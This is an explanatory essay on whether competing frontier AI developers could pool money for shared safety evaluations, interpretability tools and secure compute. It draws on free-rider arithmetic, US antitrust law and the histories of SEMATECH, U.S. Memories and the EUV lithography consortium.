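# Could Rival AI Developers Jointly Fund Shared Safety Infrastructure?

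## What rivals would pay for together, and why they might not

Competing companies sometimes share the cost of a technology they all need. Chipmakers, drug companies, nuclear utilities and oil companies have each made this kind of pooled investment, committing money, staff or equipment to one project under agreed rules on cost, control and results. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, could do the same, because they need many of the same tools to find out whether their models are dangerous and to guard them against theft. But these developers, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, also compete hard for customers, researchers and capital, so they might not agree to pay for anything together.

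### Three things a joint fund might buy

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own evaluations on the other's models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites this as an example of rivals working together on safety. The companies tested only models that were already public, so the exchange could not catch a danger before release.

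Interpretability tools are software and methods for studying what happens inside a model as it computes. A trained model consists largely of weights, an enormous set of numbers that no engineer wrote by hand, and reading them does not explain the model's behaviour. In a 2020 project called Circuits, Nick Cammarata and colleagues traced small groups of connected artificial neurons in an image-recognition network and worked out what they detected, such as curves. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) dates the serious start of the field to that project.

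Secure compute means computing facilities protected well enough to hold or test a model without its weights being stolen, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. One example would be a guarded data centre where a rival's staff could test a developer's unreleased model without any copy leaving the building. Such a facility could in principle have allowed the 2025 exchange to cover unreleased models, although Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suspects that fear of regulators also led the two companies to limit it to public ones.

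Rivals find it easiest to pool precompetitive research, whose results they agree to share because they compete on what they build with them. A test for whether a model helps people make weapons looks like a good candidate. But precompetitive research is hard to separate from product development. Trout counts reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, as safety research, but notes that it is central to today's commercial systems. A better version of the method makes a better product. An interpretability tool that showed a developer why its model fails at some task would also improve the product, and a developer that owned one might well prefer not to share it.

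### Why one developer would spend too little

Some safety work pays for itself. Trout points out that a chatbot that invents company policies annoys the customers who bought it, so the developer that fixes the fault wins business. The incentive can be weaker for a supplier whose improvements benefit many other firms. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider selling to several competing businesses. Competition generally pushes those businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, while the provider may spend less than that, because its fees do not capture all the value its safety work creates for them. The model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes.

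Developers have even less incentive to prevent catastrophes, because catastrophes are rare and mostly harm third parties, and preventing one brings in no customers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source. Trout adds that the costs of safety research come early and do not shrink if fewer people use the result, while the findings leak to competitors. Four developers that each build a test for the same danger also pay four times for much the same knowledge. As evidence that safety research is neglected, Trout cites a survey of machine-learning researchers, published by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2024, in which 70 percent wanted it to have more priority or much more. The survey offers informed opinion that there is a shortfall, but does not measure its size.

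Besides any money it saves, contributing equally to a common project sets each developer back less against its rivals than making the same effort alone. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three developers that divide their compute among customers, capability research, and safety research. A catastrophe at any of the three destroys what all of them have at stake, so each developer weighs only part of the danger that its own speed adds, but it keeps the whole advantage of arriving early. In Gan's scenario the race lasts 18 months, and moving one percentage point of compute out of capability research delays a developer by about 0.11 months, or three days. A developer that accepts even this short delay alone improves its rivals' odds of winning, but if all three accept it, their relative positions don't change.

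Gan's figures also imply a limit on what a safety fund could achieve. In the scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent when every developer spends 5 percent of compute on safety. It falls to 53.6 percent if they all spend 25 percent, and to 4.1 percent under a common rule on the pace of research. The 75 percent is an assumption taken from a published scenario, so the gap between the remedies is more informative than the levels.

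Shared safety infrastructure may also help indirectly, by making it easier for rivals to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that watch each other and choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate. In their model, faster safety progress widens the range of conditions under which mutual restraint is stable, but never rules out a race altogether. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities for longer. If that is right, shared evaluations of unreleased models could help partly by letting rivals learn about one another's capabilities.

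### Four firms and a project that costs 100

Free-riding means benefiting from something others paid for without contributing to it, and it can stop a project that everyone wants. Suppose a shared set of evaluations costs 100 and is worth 40 to each of four firms, whether or not they paid. Together the firms would get 160 in value for 100, but a firm that built the set alone would lose 60, so none does.

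| Firms paying | Each pays | Each payer's gain | Each outsider's gain | Each payer's gain if public money covers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 15 | no outsider | 27.5 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 6.7 | 40 | 23.3 |
| 2 | 50 | −10, so no project | 0 | 15 |
| 1 | 100 | −60, so no project | 0 | −10, so no project |

If all four firms split the cost equally, each gains 15. But a firm that expects the other three to pay does better by staying out, because it then gains 40. The other three still gain 6.7 each, so they have reason to continue without it. If a second firm leaves, the project fails. So in one stable outcome, three firms pay and one free-rides, and every firm would like to be the free-rider. In another, no firm pays, because a single firm that decided to pay would achieve nothing alone.

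If each of the four firms decides without knowing what the others will do, and nobody pays unless at least three sign up, a firm is indifferent between joining and staying out when 15p³ + 20p²(1 − p) = 40p³, where p is the chance that any one firm joins. This gives p = 4/9. The chance that three or more join is then about 23 percent, so the project usually fails even though it is worth far more than it costs. Real companies talk to each other first, and they could agree to go ahead only if all four sign, so that any one refusal would stop the project. But a firm could still refuse and bet that the other three will change their minds and go ahead without it, since each would still gain 6.7.

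If non-payers get nothing, every firm that expects the rest to join prefers to join too. Even with imperfect exclusion, a firm does better by paying as long as outsiders get less than 15 of the 40. Non-payers can be kept out of a guarded data centre, but not stopped from using a published interpretability method. Keeping the method secret would defeat much of the purpose, because a developer without the tools may cause the accident that everyone else was paying to prevent. Trout makes the related point that one careless company could damage the whole industry's reputation.

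If a government matches the firms' money pound for pound, the four firms pay 12.5 each and gain 27.5. The project can now go ahead with only two payers, who gain 15 each. Free-riding remains attractive, since a firm that doesn't pay still gets 40, but it is less likely to stop the project. Under the same assumption of independent decisions, the chance that the project goes ahead rises from 23 percent to about 58 percent.

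Britain has tried a version of the mixture with its AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use AI to detect and counter biological threats. The lab starts with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The companies are contributing in kind rather than in cash, through compute and model credits, access to models and technical support. Credits valued at a company's own prices may cost it much less than their face value. The lab is evidence that two rivals will contribute alongside public money, but only weak evidence of what they would pay for tests of their own models, because its purpose is defence against disease.

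A law could remove the choice by requiring each of the four to pay 25, which would leave each 15 ahead. The shares would then be hard to set, because a firm that valued the project at only 20 would lose 5 by paying a quarter of the cost. Trout describes an indirect route, in which the law requires developers to insure against catastrophic accidents. If they did so through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, their premiums would in effect pay for joint safety research. Trout concedes that no insurer would fund research on speculative ways of building AI that are unrelated to the products it covers.

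### Four ways to pool

A grant fund collects money from several companies and gives it to outside researchers. A board or an administrator picks the projects, and donors have little influence beyond the terms they set at the start. The researchers usually own their work and publish it. One example is the AI Safety Fund, which frontier developers support through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. A grant fund is cheap to set up and donors need to reveal very little to each other, but companies that don't contribute can also use the published research.

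A consortium is an organisation that several firms fund and govern together for a defined purpose. In a membership consortium, members pay regular dues, often scaled to their sales, and choose the board that sets the research programme. The consortium may own the results and license them to members, or members may own them jointly. Either way, members can charge outsiders for the results or delay their access, which gives firms a reason to join. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported plans for an industry standards body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers. Such a body could grow into a consortium that commissions tests as well as rules.

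Rival developers can invest in a common supplier, a separate company that sells to all of them. They buy shares in it or pay for development in advance. The supplier's management stays in control, subject to any votes the shares carry, and the supplier keeps the patents and software. Firms that did not invest can usually buy the finished product too, but shareholders recover part of the benefit if their shares rise in value. This arrangement seems natural for secure hardware but is awkward for evaluations, because a testing company owned by the developers it tests would have reason to be lenient.

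A jointly owned facility is a physical asset, and the clearest example for AI is a guarded data centre. The owners appoint its board, normally in proportion to their stakes. They have to settle separately, in the contract, who owns the results. A developer that brings in its own model will want to keep what it learns there, while the owners would share whatever the facility's own staff produce, such as testing software. This form offers the firmest control over access but requires the most money before anyone can use the facility.

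### The minimum of antitrust law

Each of these arrangements requires an agreement between competitors, which can raise problems under American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it mainly in two ways. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output are usually illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them as a type, without proof of harm in the particular case. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, examining an agreement's actual purpose and effects on competition and weighing the benefits against the harm.

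If four developers split the cost of a test of hacking ability, a court would most likely apply the rule of reason. If the same four agreed to hold back any model that failed the test, a court could see that as an agreement to restrict output, and Felstead treats such coordinated pauses as one of the hard cases. A developer that pauses without any agreement runs little risk under section 1. A fund that pays only for the test is therefore legally safer, but it leaves each developer free to ignore the result.

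The Justice Department can bring civil and criminal antitrust cases, and the Federal Trade Commission can bring civil ones. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents. Felstead notes that private plaintiffs, including businesses, bring most antitrust suits. A private plaintiff who wins can collect treble damages, or three times the loss. For example, a startup that proved a consortium's rules had cost it $50 million could recover $150 million. Congress has reduced this penalty for some joint research.

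It is unclear how much these rules hold developers back. Part of Felstead's evidence is Anthropic's request to regulators for clearer guidance, and a company has an interest in looser rules whatever it plans to do under them. But the worry is reasonable, because even if a sympathetic administration declines to prosecute, it cannot stop a customer or competitor from suing.

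## SEMATECH and the shared cost of chipmaking research

American chipmakers also worried about antitrust suits in the early 1980s. Congress eased that worry for joint research with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, and three years later chipmakers founded SEMATECH (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology"). Fourteen firms joined, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, call it perhaps the most significant private research consortium since the Act. The consortium lasted until 2015, but its members ended up funding different joint research from what they had planned.

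### The Japanese model and the American crisis

Making a chip takes more than a hundred steps, in which machines print and etch layers of circuitry onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. The maker can test the chips only near the end. Early in the production of a complex chip, as few as 10 or 15 percent of the chips on a wafer may work, and with experience the figure climbs to 80 percent or more, according to *SEMATECH 1990* (Mayer 1990), a report for the federal council that reviewed the consortium's progress. A firm that learns faster than its rivals therefore has much lower costs.

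In the late 1970s, Japanese firms worked together, with government support, on the VLSI projects, named after the "very large-scale integration" of components on a single chip. Flamm and Wang report that people in Japan and the United States credited these projects with greatly improving the Japanese firms' abilities, though they also mention a revisionist account. In 1985 Japan overtook the United States as the largest producer of chips. A Pentagon task force then compared 25 chip products and processes and found Japanese companies ahead in 12 and American ones in only 5, according to *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress. The task force concluded that the American industry's decline would damage the country's defence, which relied on having better technology than its opponents.

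Chip executives used the alarm to lobby for public money. Charles Sporck, who ran National Semiconductor, spent so much time lobbying that he nearly let his own company fail, a former SEMATECH chief told MIT Technology Review (2011). The executives won a five-year commitment of $100 million a year from the Defense Department, which members had to match. The law limited public money, including state and local funds, to half of the cost. Members could therefore get two dollars of research for each dollar they put in.

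### Dues, borrowed engineers and rights to results

According to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), each member paid dues of 1 percent of its semiconductor sales, with a floor of $1 million and a cap of $15 million. A member that mainly built computers could pay based on the value of the chips it bought instead. Because of the floor and cap, a firm with $20 million in chip sales would have owed 5 percent of them, and a firm with $5 billion only 0.3 percent. Flamm and Wang instead put the cap at 15 percent of members' total payments, which also comes to $15 million when the total is $100 million. Intel reportedly spent about $17 million a year on SEMATECH, which fits their account better, because a percentage cap could exceed $15 million if members paid more in total.

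Members committed for four years and had to give two years' notice before leaving. Each member had a seat on both the board and a technical advisory board, as did an association of American equipment suppliers. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, approved the annual plans and sent a non-voting manager to board meetings. Before releasing any money in 1988, DARPA insisted that SEMATECH set clearer milestones and spend at least a fifth of its budget outside its site. SEMATECH's chief administrative officer told GAO that DARPA had improved the planning without micromanaging it.

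Members also lent engineers. About 220 of the 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas, were on loan, for 6 to 30 months. The more a member paid, the more people it could send, and in September 1989 the numbers ranged from 3 to 27. Companies are tempted to lend the people they can most easily spare. To encourage members to send good engineers, SEMATECH promised not to hire any of them permanently without the employer's consent. Several executives said that knowledge spread most easily through this kind of personal contact. The same may well be true of AI evaluations, since running one takes judgement that written instructions don't fully convey.

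At first, SEMATECH shared its knowledge only with members for two years, after which other American firms could license it for a nominal royalty. Equipment makers could not sell machines developed with SEMATECH's help to non-members for a year. These rules discouraged free-riding, but they also hurt the equipment makers, which lost potential customers for their newest machines. After strong protests, SEMATECH suspended the one-year ban in 1991 and later dropped the two-year licence rule. Suppliers could then sell to anyone, including the members' Japanese competitors, but members kept the right to order new machines first, which could put them six to nine months ahead.

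A head start could also be a workable compromise for some AI safety tools. Members might receive a new interpretability method a few months before everyone else. But any delay in sharing a test that detects an immediate danger would be hard to defend.

### From a shared factory to stronger suppliers

*Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration* (Link, Teece and Finan, 1996) describes SEMATECH's original mission as running a pilot factory where members could improve their manufacturing processes. The first plan put more than 80 percent of the budget into work at the consortium's own site. The factory was to make chips with increasingly fine circuit lines, from 0.8 microns (millionths of a metre) at the start to 0.35 microns by 1993. In an early success, SEMATECH gave its factory design to more than 200 people from member companies at a workshop in November 1988, and six members planned to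 copy the technology.

Then an internal study found that members intended to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) attributes the 1989 change of plan to this study. The members, though rivals, turned out to be fairly open with each other, and many discovered that they had been guarding similar process secrets. Secrecy may have limited what the pilot factory could do, but it does not seem to be why the factory failed.

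The decline of American equipment suppliers threatened every SEMATECH member. Chipmakers told Mayer that several Japanese suppliers had held back advanced machines from American firms for two years or more. No member could afford to rescue the American equipment industry alone, and any supplier it did rescue would also have sold to its rivals. SEMATECH therefore raised the share of its budget spent on outside research from 20 percent in 1988 to a planned 53 percent, or $137 million, in 1990. About half of that was for lithography, the printing of circuit patterns. By 1992 the consortium was using only about 60 percent of its factory's capacity. Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994), in *SEMATECH and collaborative research*, write that its original aim of developing next-generation manufacturing technology had proved hard to achieve.

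SEMATECH also worked on things that no member would gain much by owning. It developed common methods for testing new machines and common standards for connecting them. A supplier that had customised its machines for each buyer could now work to one standard, and one member told GAO that this would not have happened if the firms had continued to act alone. Members also drew up joint technical roadmaps, which set out what the industry would need to be able to do and by when. According to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, about 80 percent of the research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years.

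SEMATECH's common test methods are its closest parallel to shared AI evaluations. An outside tester that has to satisfy four developers with four sets of requirements wastes effort as those suppliers did. But chipmakers were testing machines they were about to buy, so they wanted the tests to find every fault. AI developers would be paying for tests of their own products, so they would have reason to prefer lenient ones.

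### Did the members do less research?

Irwin and Klenow asked whether SEMATECH changed how much its members spent on research in total, including their dues. They collected the accounts of 71 American companies classified as semiconductor firms for the years 1970 to 1993. Only six of the 14 members were in the sample, because the others, such as IBM, had other main businesses. The basic equation was:

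R&D/sales = a × (SEMATECH member) + b × (last year's R&D/sales) + firm, year and age effects

The firm effects remove lasting differences between companies, and the year effects remove swings that hit the whole industry. The coefficient *a* is therefore the change in research spending associated with membership, relative to non-members. Estimates of *a* ranged from −1.0 to −1.8 percentage points of sales.

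Irwin and Klenow used a value of 1.4 percentage points to convert this effect into dollars. In 1991 the six members spent $2.2 billion on research, or 10.6 percent of sales. Without SEMATECH, on this estimate, they would have spent 12 percent, or about $300 million more. The reduction is 9 percent of all the research in the sample, and about 12 percent of the members' own. Members' research still rose as a share of sales, from an average of 10.5 percent before 1988 to 11.4 percent afterwards, but non-members' research rose much more, from 7.4 to 11.3 percent.

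Irwin and Klenow compare two accounts of a research consortium. In the "commitment" account, the consortium binds firms to pay for research that would help their rivals and that none would do alone, so total spending rises. In the "sharing" account, the consortium does research once that each member used to do separately, so total spending falls without any loss of knowledge. Suppose 14 equal members each pay 1 percent of sales and the government matches the total. The consortium then spends the equivalent of 28 percent of one member's sales. Let θ be the value to a member of a dollar of consortium research relative to a dollar of its own. Each member can cut its own research by 28θ percent of sales without losing anything, and after paying dues it saves 28θ − 1 percent. If θ is 0.1, the saving is 1.8 percent of sales, the top of the estimated range.

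The real members were very unequal, and the estimate looks rather large in dollars. The six firms paid at most about $15 million each in dues. For their total spending, including dues, to fall by $300 million, they must have cut spending at their own laboratories by between $300 million and $390 million, while SEMATECH's whole budget was only about $200 million a year. Sharing could produce cuts that large, because one joint project can replace six separate ones, but only if each dollar the consortium spent replaced at least 25 cents of research at each of the six firms.

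Flamm and Wang later reworked the data and found that the published table had swapped two sets of results, and that one estimate of about −1 percentage point should have been about −0.01, which is practically zero. Many of the 71 firms did not make chips at all. When Flamm and Wang kept only the broad chip producers, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They then added 46 firms and extended the data to 1998, but the estimates remained imprecise and changed with the choice of firms and years. They still think SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat. The 9 percent figure is therefore best treated as a rough guess that is more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size.

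### Less duplication or less effort

Even if the fall in spending was real, it has two possible explanations. Irwin and Klenow think it more likely that members duplicated less research. When they asked all 14 past and present members about the effect on spending, only five replied. Three said that SEMATECH had not changed their total research spending, and two said that it had let them spend less by making their research more efficient. Members' profits also rose relative to non-members' profits, as they would if members were saving money on research. But the estimated rise, 5 to 7 percentage points of sales, was several times the estimated fall in research spending, so such savings could explain only part of it.

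Higher profits don't rule out less research effort either, because a firm that does less research also has higher profits for a while. In the economic models that Flamm and Wang review, a joint venture whose members choose freely how much to pay produces the least useful research of any arrangement, because each member relies on the others. SEMATECH's compulsory dues guarded against this within the consortium, but members still set their own research budgets. Productivity data might have distinguished between the two explanations, since firms that do less real research should eventually improve more slowly. Irwin and Klenow looked at productivity, but it varied so much from year to year that the results were uninformative.

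Flamm and Wang add that sharing can increase the amount of research firms do. If two firms split the cost of the preliminary work, a later project that neither could have justified alone may become profitable for both. They also argue that a consortium may need public money even if it only removes duplication, because research can be worth more to society than to the firms that pay for it, even when rivals learn nothing from it.

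For safety spending, it matters a great deal which explanation is right. Suppose four AI developers each spend $50 million a year on safety, including $10 million to build much the same test of hacking ability. If they pool this work for a total of $10 million, each saves $7.5 million. If the joint test is as good as the separate ones, nobody is less safe, and the savings could pay for research that none of them was doing. But a developer might also feel that it had done its share by joining, and trim the other $40 million. Its accounts would show lower safety spending in both cases.

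A chipmaker that does too little research eventually loses sales, but an AI developer's neglect of safety work may go unnoticed until there is an accident. Duplication is also less wasteful in safety than in chipmaking, because teams that build their tests separately will probably overlook different things. One remedy would be to require members to maintain their own safety budgets as a condition of joining. Members would then have to agree on what counts as safety spending, and they would have an incentive to stretch that definition.

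### What membership was worth

Members' estimates of their gains are high but not very reliable. Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production, a large return on $17 million a year. Link and colleagues tried to measure such returns systematically for a sample of projects that SEMATECH had completed by April 1993. Flamm and Wang point out that members had never consistently tracked their gains, which makes their later estimates somewhat suspect. Link and colleagues counted the benefit as zero where a company would not guess, and thought they had probably underestimated the returns as a result. They did not try to measure the benefit to society.

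Link and Finan, in *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research*, note a "conspicuous absence" of detailed work on what members of research consortia get for their money. Silicon Semiconductor reported that, after SEMATECH had operated for nearly 20 years, one of its strategists claimed it gave members a return of 540 percent a year, but he was recommending SEMATECH's model to other industries at the time.

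Share prices provide evidence of SEMATECH's value that does not depend on its members' opinions. In a 1996 dissertation that Flamm and Wang summarise, John Horrigan studied how share prices reacted to SEMATECH's technical announcements. Shares in members that both made and used chips, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, rose strongly, but the announcements had little effect on specialist chipmakers such as Intel. Some non-members also seemed to gain, which suggests that part of the benefit reached companies outside the consortium. If the same pattern held in AI, developers that build many products on their own models might value a shared fund more than those that mainly sell access to a model.

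The best evidence that members valued SEMATECH is that they increased their contributions when the federal subsidy ended in 1996. They are therefore unlikely to have stayed only for the public money, although several of the dissatisfied firms had already left by then.

It is much harder to say whether SEMATECH saved the American chip industry. The industry did recover, but Irwin and Klenow list several other causes. The dollar fell sharply, a trade agreement with Japan limited foreign competition, and the market shifted from memory chips to microprocessors. GAO's *Federal Research*, a progress report from July 1992, called SEMATECH's contribution to the recovery unclear. An AI safety fund would be even harder to judge, because its successes would be accidents that did not happen. The fund could at least avoid one of SEMATECH's mistakes by recording from the start what each member was spending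 and what that member would otherwise have built itself.

### Who left, who stayed out and who joined later

The change of plan in 1989 suited some members better than others. Mayer explains that the largest already had advanced manufacturing processes and saw SEMATECH mainly as a way to keep good American suppliers in business. Smaller members had hoped to get process technology from it. Mayer warned in 1990 that the change would test the alliance. LSI Logic and Micron announced their withdrawal in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had strayed from developing processes for advanced chips towards giving cash to equipment companies. The press reported in 1994 that AT&T had also given notice.

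An AI fund could also lose members if it started with evaluations and later put most of its money into secure compute. A two-year notice period would make a departure less disruptive but would not prevent it. If SEMATECH had instead fixed its programme at the start, it would have kept running a pilot factory while its members' suppliers collapsed.

Many small chipmakers never joined. Executives at firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues, or spare their best engineers for a year or more. GAO interviewed executives of ten non-members, and most said their firms had stayed out mainly because they were small. The ten firms had generally received slight benefits at most, although five of the executives thought SEMATECH was making the American industry at least moderately more competitive. GAO suggested a cheaper associate membership that would give small firms access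 to parts of the programme. But the president of VLSI Research, a firm that monitored the industry, warned that members would have little reason to pay if outsiders got comparable benefits.

The federal money was meant to last five years. Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992) argued that SEMATECH's record was a warning to policymakers, not a model, but Congress renewed the subsidy in 1993. GAO had pointed out that the government had no criteria for deciding when to end it. In 1994, SEMATECH announced that it would give up the subsidy. According to some reports, both sides had understood from the beginning that the money would stop after ten years if the consortium succeeded.

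The members became more open to foreign firms over the same period. SEMATECH was founded to beat foreign rivals, and in 1988 it turned away a Japanese company with operations in the United States (Hitachi, according to Irwin and Klenow, or NEC, according to Flamm and Wang). In 1995 it decided to work with foreign companies on the move to larger wafers, and by the early 2000s five of the 13 members sharing its costs were foreign. Japanese firms had meanwhile formed new consortia of their own, influenced by SEMATECH. SEMATECH moved from Texas to Albany in 2007, after New York State offered funding, and a state university absorbed what was left of it in 2015.

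### The venture that never raised its money

In June 1989, while SEMATECH was changing its plans, seven American companies announced a more ambitious project, U.S. Memories. The jointly owned company was to make DRAM chips, the standard memory in computers, using a design licensed from IBM. Four of the backers were chipmakers and three were computer companies, and all seven already shared research costs as members of SEMATECH.

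The plan called for $500 million from the partners and another $500 million in loans. Partners also had to promise to buy an agreed share of their chips from the new company. The plan included no government money, which one commentator quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1989) considered an advantage because it would mean fewer political requirements.

The idea arose during a chip shortage that later ended. The price of a one-megabit chip fell from $40 in June 1988 to $14 a year later, according to Physics Today's *Transpacific and Transatlantic Alliances Emerge in Chip Industry*, and Mayer reports that it had halved again by December 1989. Apple and Sun Microsystems refused to join. By December the original seven had put up about $170 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Memories May Extend Deadline* (1989). The venture's president, Sanford Kane, cut the plan to a single factory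 requiring only $150 million from partners, but he now wanted guaranteed buyers for at least 75 percent of its output.

In January 1990 Kane met representatives of 11 companies in a Dallas hotel and asked for firm commitments. The chairman put up a board with one column for the money each company would invest and another for the chips it would buy. The Los Angeles Times' *Chip Venture Lacked Money and Customers* (1990) reports that the companies could not reach even $150 million between them, and that of the computer makers only IBM and Digital Equipment would promise to buy a significant part of their chips from the venture. The $170 million had evidently not been a binding commitment, and Kane gave up within days.

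The organisers blamed short-sighted American managers and Japanese chipmakers, whose price cuts had made the venture look unnecessary. T. J. Rodgers, the president of Cypress, called the venture "a lousy investment, a sucker's deal" in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Memories Folds Up, Cites Lack of Interest* (1990). But the companies that refused had sensible reasons. Joining would have tied them to a supplier that might turn out to be neither the best nor the cheapest. Mayer adds that new factories in Korea and Europe had made it less likely that Japanese producers could control supply. Companies also had an incentive to free-ride, since a new source of chips would have helped every computer maker, including those that had not paid for it. The Los Angeles Times' *Plan to Make Memory Chips in U.S. Fails* reported that a venture capitalist's 1988 attempt to start a similar company had also failed,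 attracting plenty of interest but no large industrial partner.

SEMATECH had asked much less of its members. The largest paid about $15 million a year, the government matched the members' contributions, and nobody had to buy anything. The two ventures differed in too many ways to tell which difference was decisive. Still, a shared programme of AI evaluations would look more like SEMATECH, and a jointly owned secure data centre would look more like U.S. Memories, because it would need a large sum before it opened and firm promises from developers to use it. If the price of ordinary computing fell in the meantime, or if a developer built a secure facility of its own, those promises would be as hard to get as the ones Kane asked for in Dallas.

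## How chipmakers paid for the next generation of lithography

SEMATECH had spent heavily on lithography suppliers, but ten years after its founding, American firms still held only a small share of that market. In 1997 a group of chipmakers began paying government laboratories to develop the next kind of lithography machine. In 2012 three of the largest chipmakers invested directly in ASML, a Dutch toolmaker. ASML eventually delivered the machine and is now the only company that makes one.

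### A machine too risky for one supplier

A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. It repeats this dozens of times to build up a chip. Finer lines need shorter wavelengths. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth the wavelength of the lasers chipmakers used before it. But air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum, with almost flawless mirrors instead of lenses. Lasers produce the light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin every second (VerWey, 2024, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*).

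In 1997 nobody knew whether EUV would work in a factory, or whether another method would beat it. IBM favoured X-rays and Bell Laboratories favoured electron beams. According to Solid State Technology's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997), companies had spent about $1 billion on X-ray lithography over 15 years without putting it into production. A SEMATECH task force that year ranked EUV fourth among the candidates. A toolmaker would lose its investment if it chose the wrong method, and would wait many years for its first sale even if it chose the right one. The Japanese toolmakers Canon and Nikon both chose wrongly at first. Canon gave up on X-rays around 2001 and Nikon gave up on electron beams in 2005.

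The cost also kept growing. Hacker's *How ASML took over the world* cites estimates that the industry had invested more than $20 billion in EUV by 2014, still with no guarantee of a return. Chipmakers had more reason than toolmakers to share this risk, because they needed finer circuits and cared little which company sold them the machine.

### EUV LLC and the national laboratories

Three Department of Energy laboratories, Livermore, Sandia and Berkeley, did much of the early American work on EUV. When budget cuts ended the department's EUV programme in the mid-1990s, Intel paid to keep the researchers together. Its research director, John Carruthers, had concluded that the company's only good option was a billion-dollar bet on an industry-wide project. According to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*, Intel's chief executive, Andy Grove, pounded the table in anger at the idea but went along because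 Intel co-founder Gordon Moore saw no alternative.

Moore then publicly asked other companies to join. Only Motorola and AMD, Intel's main rival in processors, had joined by the time the partners announced EUV LLC in September 1997, although the minimum contribution was just $5 million. Moore explained that companies dislike raising their research spending in the middle of a budget year. Micron, IBM and the German chipmaker Infineon joined later.

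In Intel's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Conference Call* (1997), the energy secretary, Federico Peña, said the companies would pay $130 million towards the laboratories' costs and contribute another $120 million in materials, equipment and their own staff. Many accounts instead say that the companies paid the laboratories the full $250 million over three years. The companies later extended the programme, and Sandia Lab News' *EUVL CRADA extended to 2005* reported that the extension allowed up to $65 million more.

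The legal basis was a cooperative research and development agreement, a type of contract that Congress created so that federal laboratories could work with companies. The laboratory may contribute staff and equipment but may not give the company money. Here the companies covered the whole cost. In return, EUV LLC received exclusive use of the resulting inventions for EUV lithography, while the laboratories kept the rights to use them for anything else. The government also kept a free licence for its own purposes, as it does in every such agreement (Schacht and McLoughlin, *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology*, 1998). In exceptional circumstances, the government could require the company to license the inventions to others.

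Dividing rights by use could also make AI developers more willing to share interpretability tools. The developers that paid for a tool could have exclusive rights to use it in product development, while anyone could use it to check a model for dangerous behaviour. This boundary would be hard to police, because an engineer who learns why a model fails can use that knowledge for both purposes.

EUV LLC planned to license its technology to toolmakers rather than build machines itself. The toolmakers would deliver their first machines to EUV LLC's members. Members therefore got a head start over other chipmakers, much as SEMATECH's members had.

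### Which toolmakers could take part

At the time, Nikon had 50 percent of the market for the machines that expose wafers, Canon had 29 percent and ASML had 10 percent. American toolmakers together had less than 10 percent. EUV LLC was negotiating with several suppliers, including Nikon. Dunn says in *The EUV-LLC and the systems integration question* that the chipmakers did not care which country the vendor came from, as long as the machines worked and arrived on time.

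American toolmakers did object to giving the work to foreign companies. The president of one, Ultratech Stepper, told Dunn it would begin "the erosion and ultimate destruction of the lithography business in this country". The first reporter to question Peña asked how he would stop Japanese firms from benefiting. Peña replied that any foreign company would have to manufacture in the United States for the first two years. The Commerce Department also hosted a forum on a possible second consortium, made up of American companies.

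The government had not invested in EUV LLC, but it had paid for the earlier research and owned the laboratories, which gave it a say over licences. It refused to let Nikon and Canon have them. Intel pushed to admit ASML instead, partly because members did not want to depend on Silicon Valley Group, the only established American toolmaker in the partnership, which had only about 5 percent of the market. ASML joined in June 1999. VerWey reports that it promised to build an American factory comparable to its Dutch one, buy 55 percent of the components for its EUV machines from American suppliers, and share what it learned in a parallel European programme. Hacker adds that nobody enforced the promise about components.

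Two years later ASML bought Silicon Valley Group. American security officials allowed the purchase on condition that ASML tried to sell the group's optics subsidiary, Tinsley, or ran it under restrictions, according to ASML's *ASM Lithography and Silicon Valley Group receive CFIUS approval* (2001). The purchase put the last American lithography toolmaker under Dutch ownership and left ASML as the only established toolmaker with full access to the consortium's results. EUV LLC's former head later wrote that the partners should have realised earlier that the government would block licences for Japanese companies, and that this mistake had prevented real competition in EUV machines.

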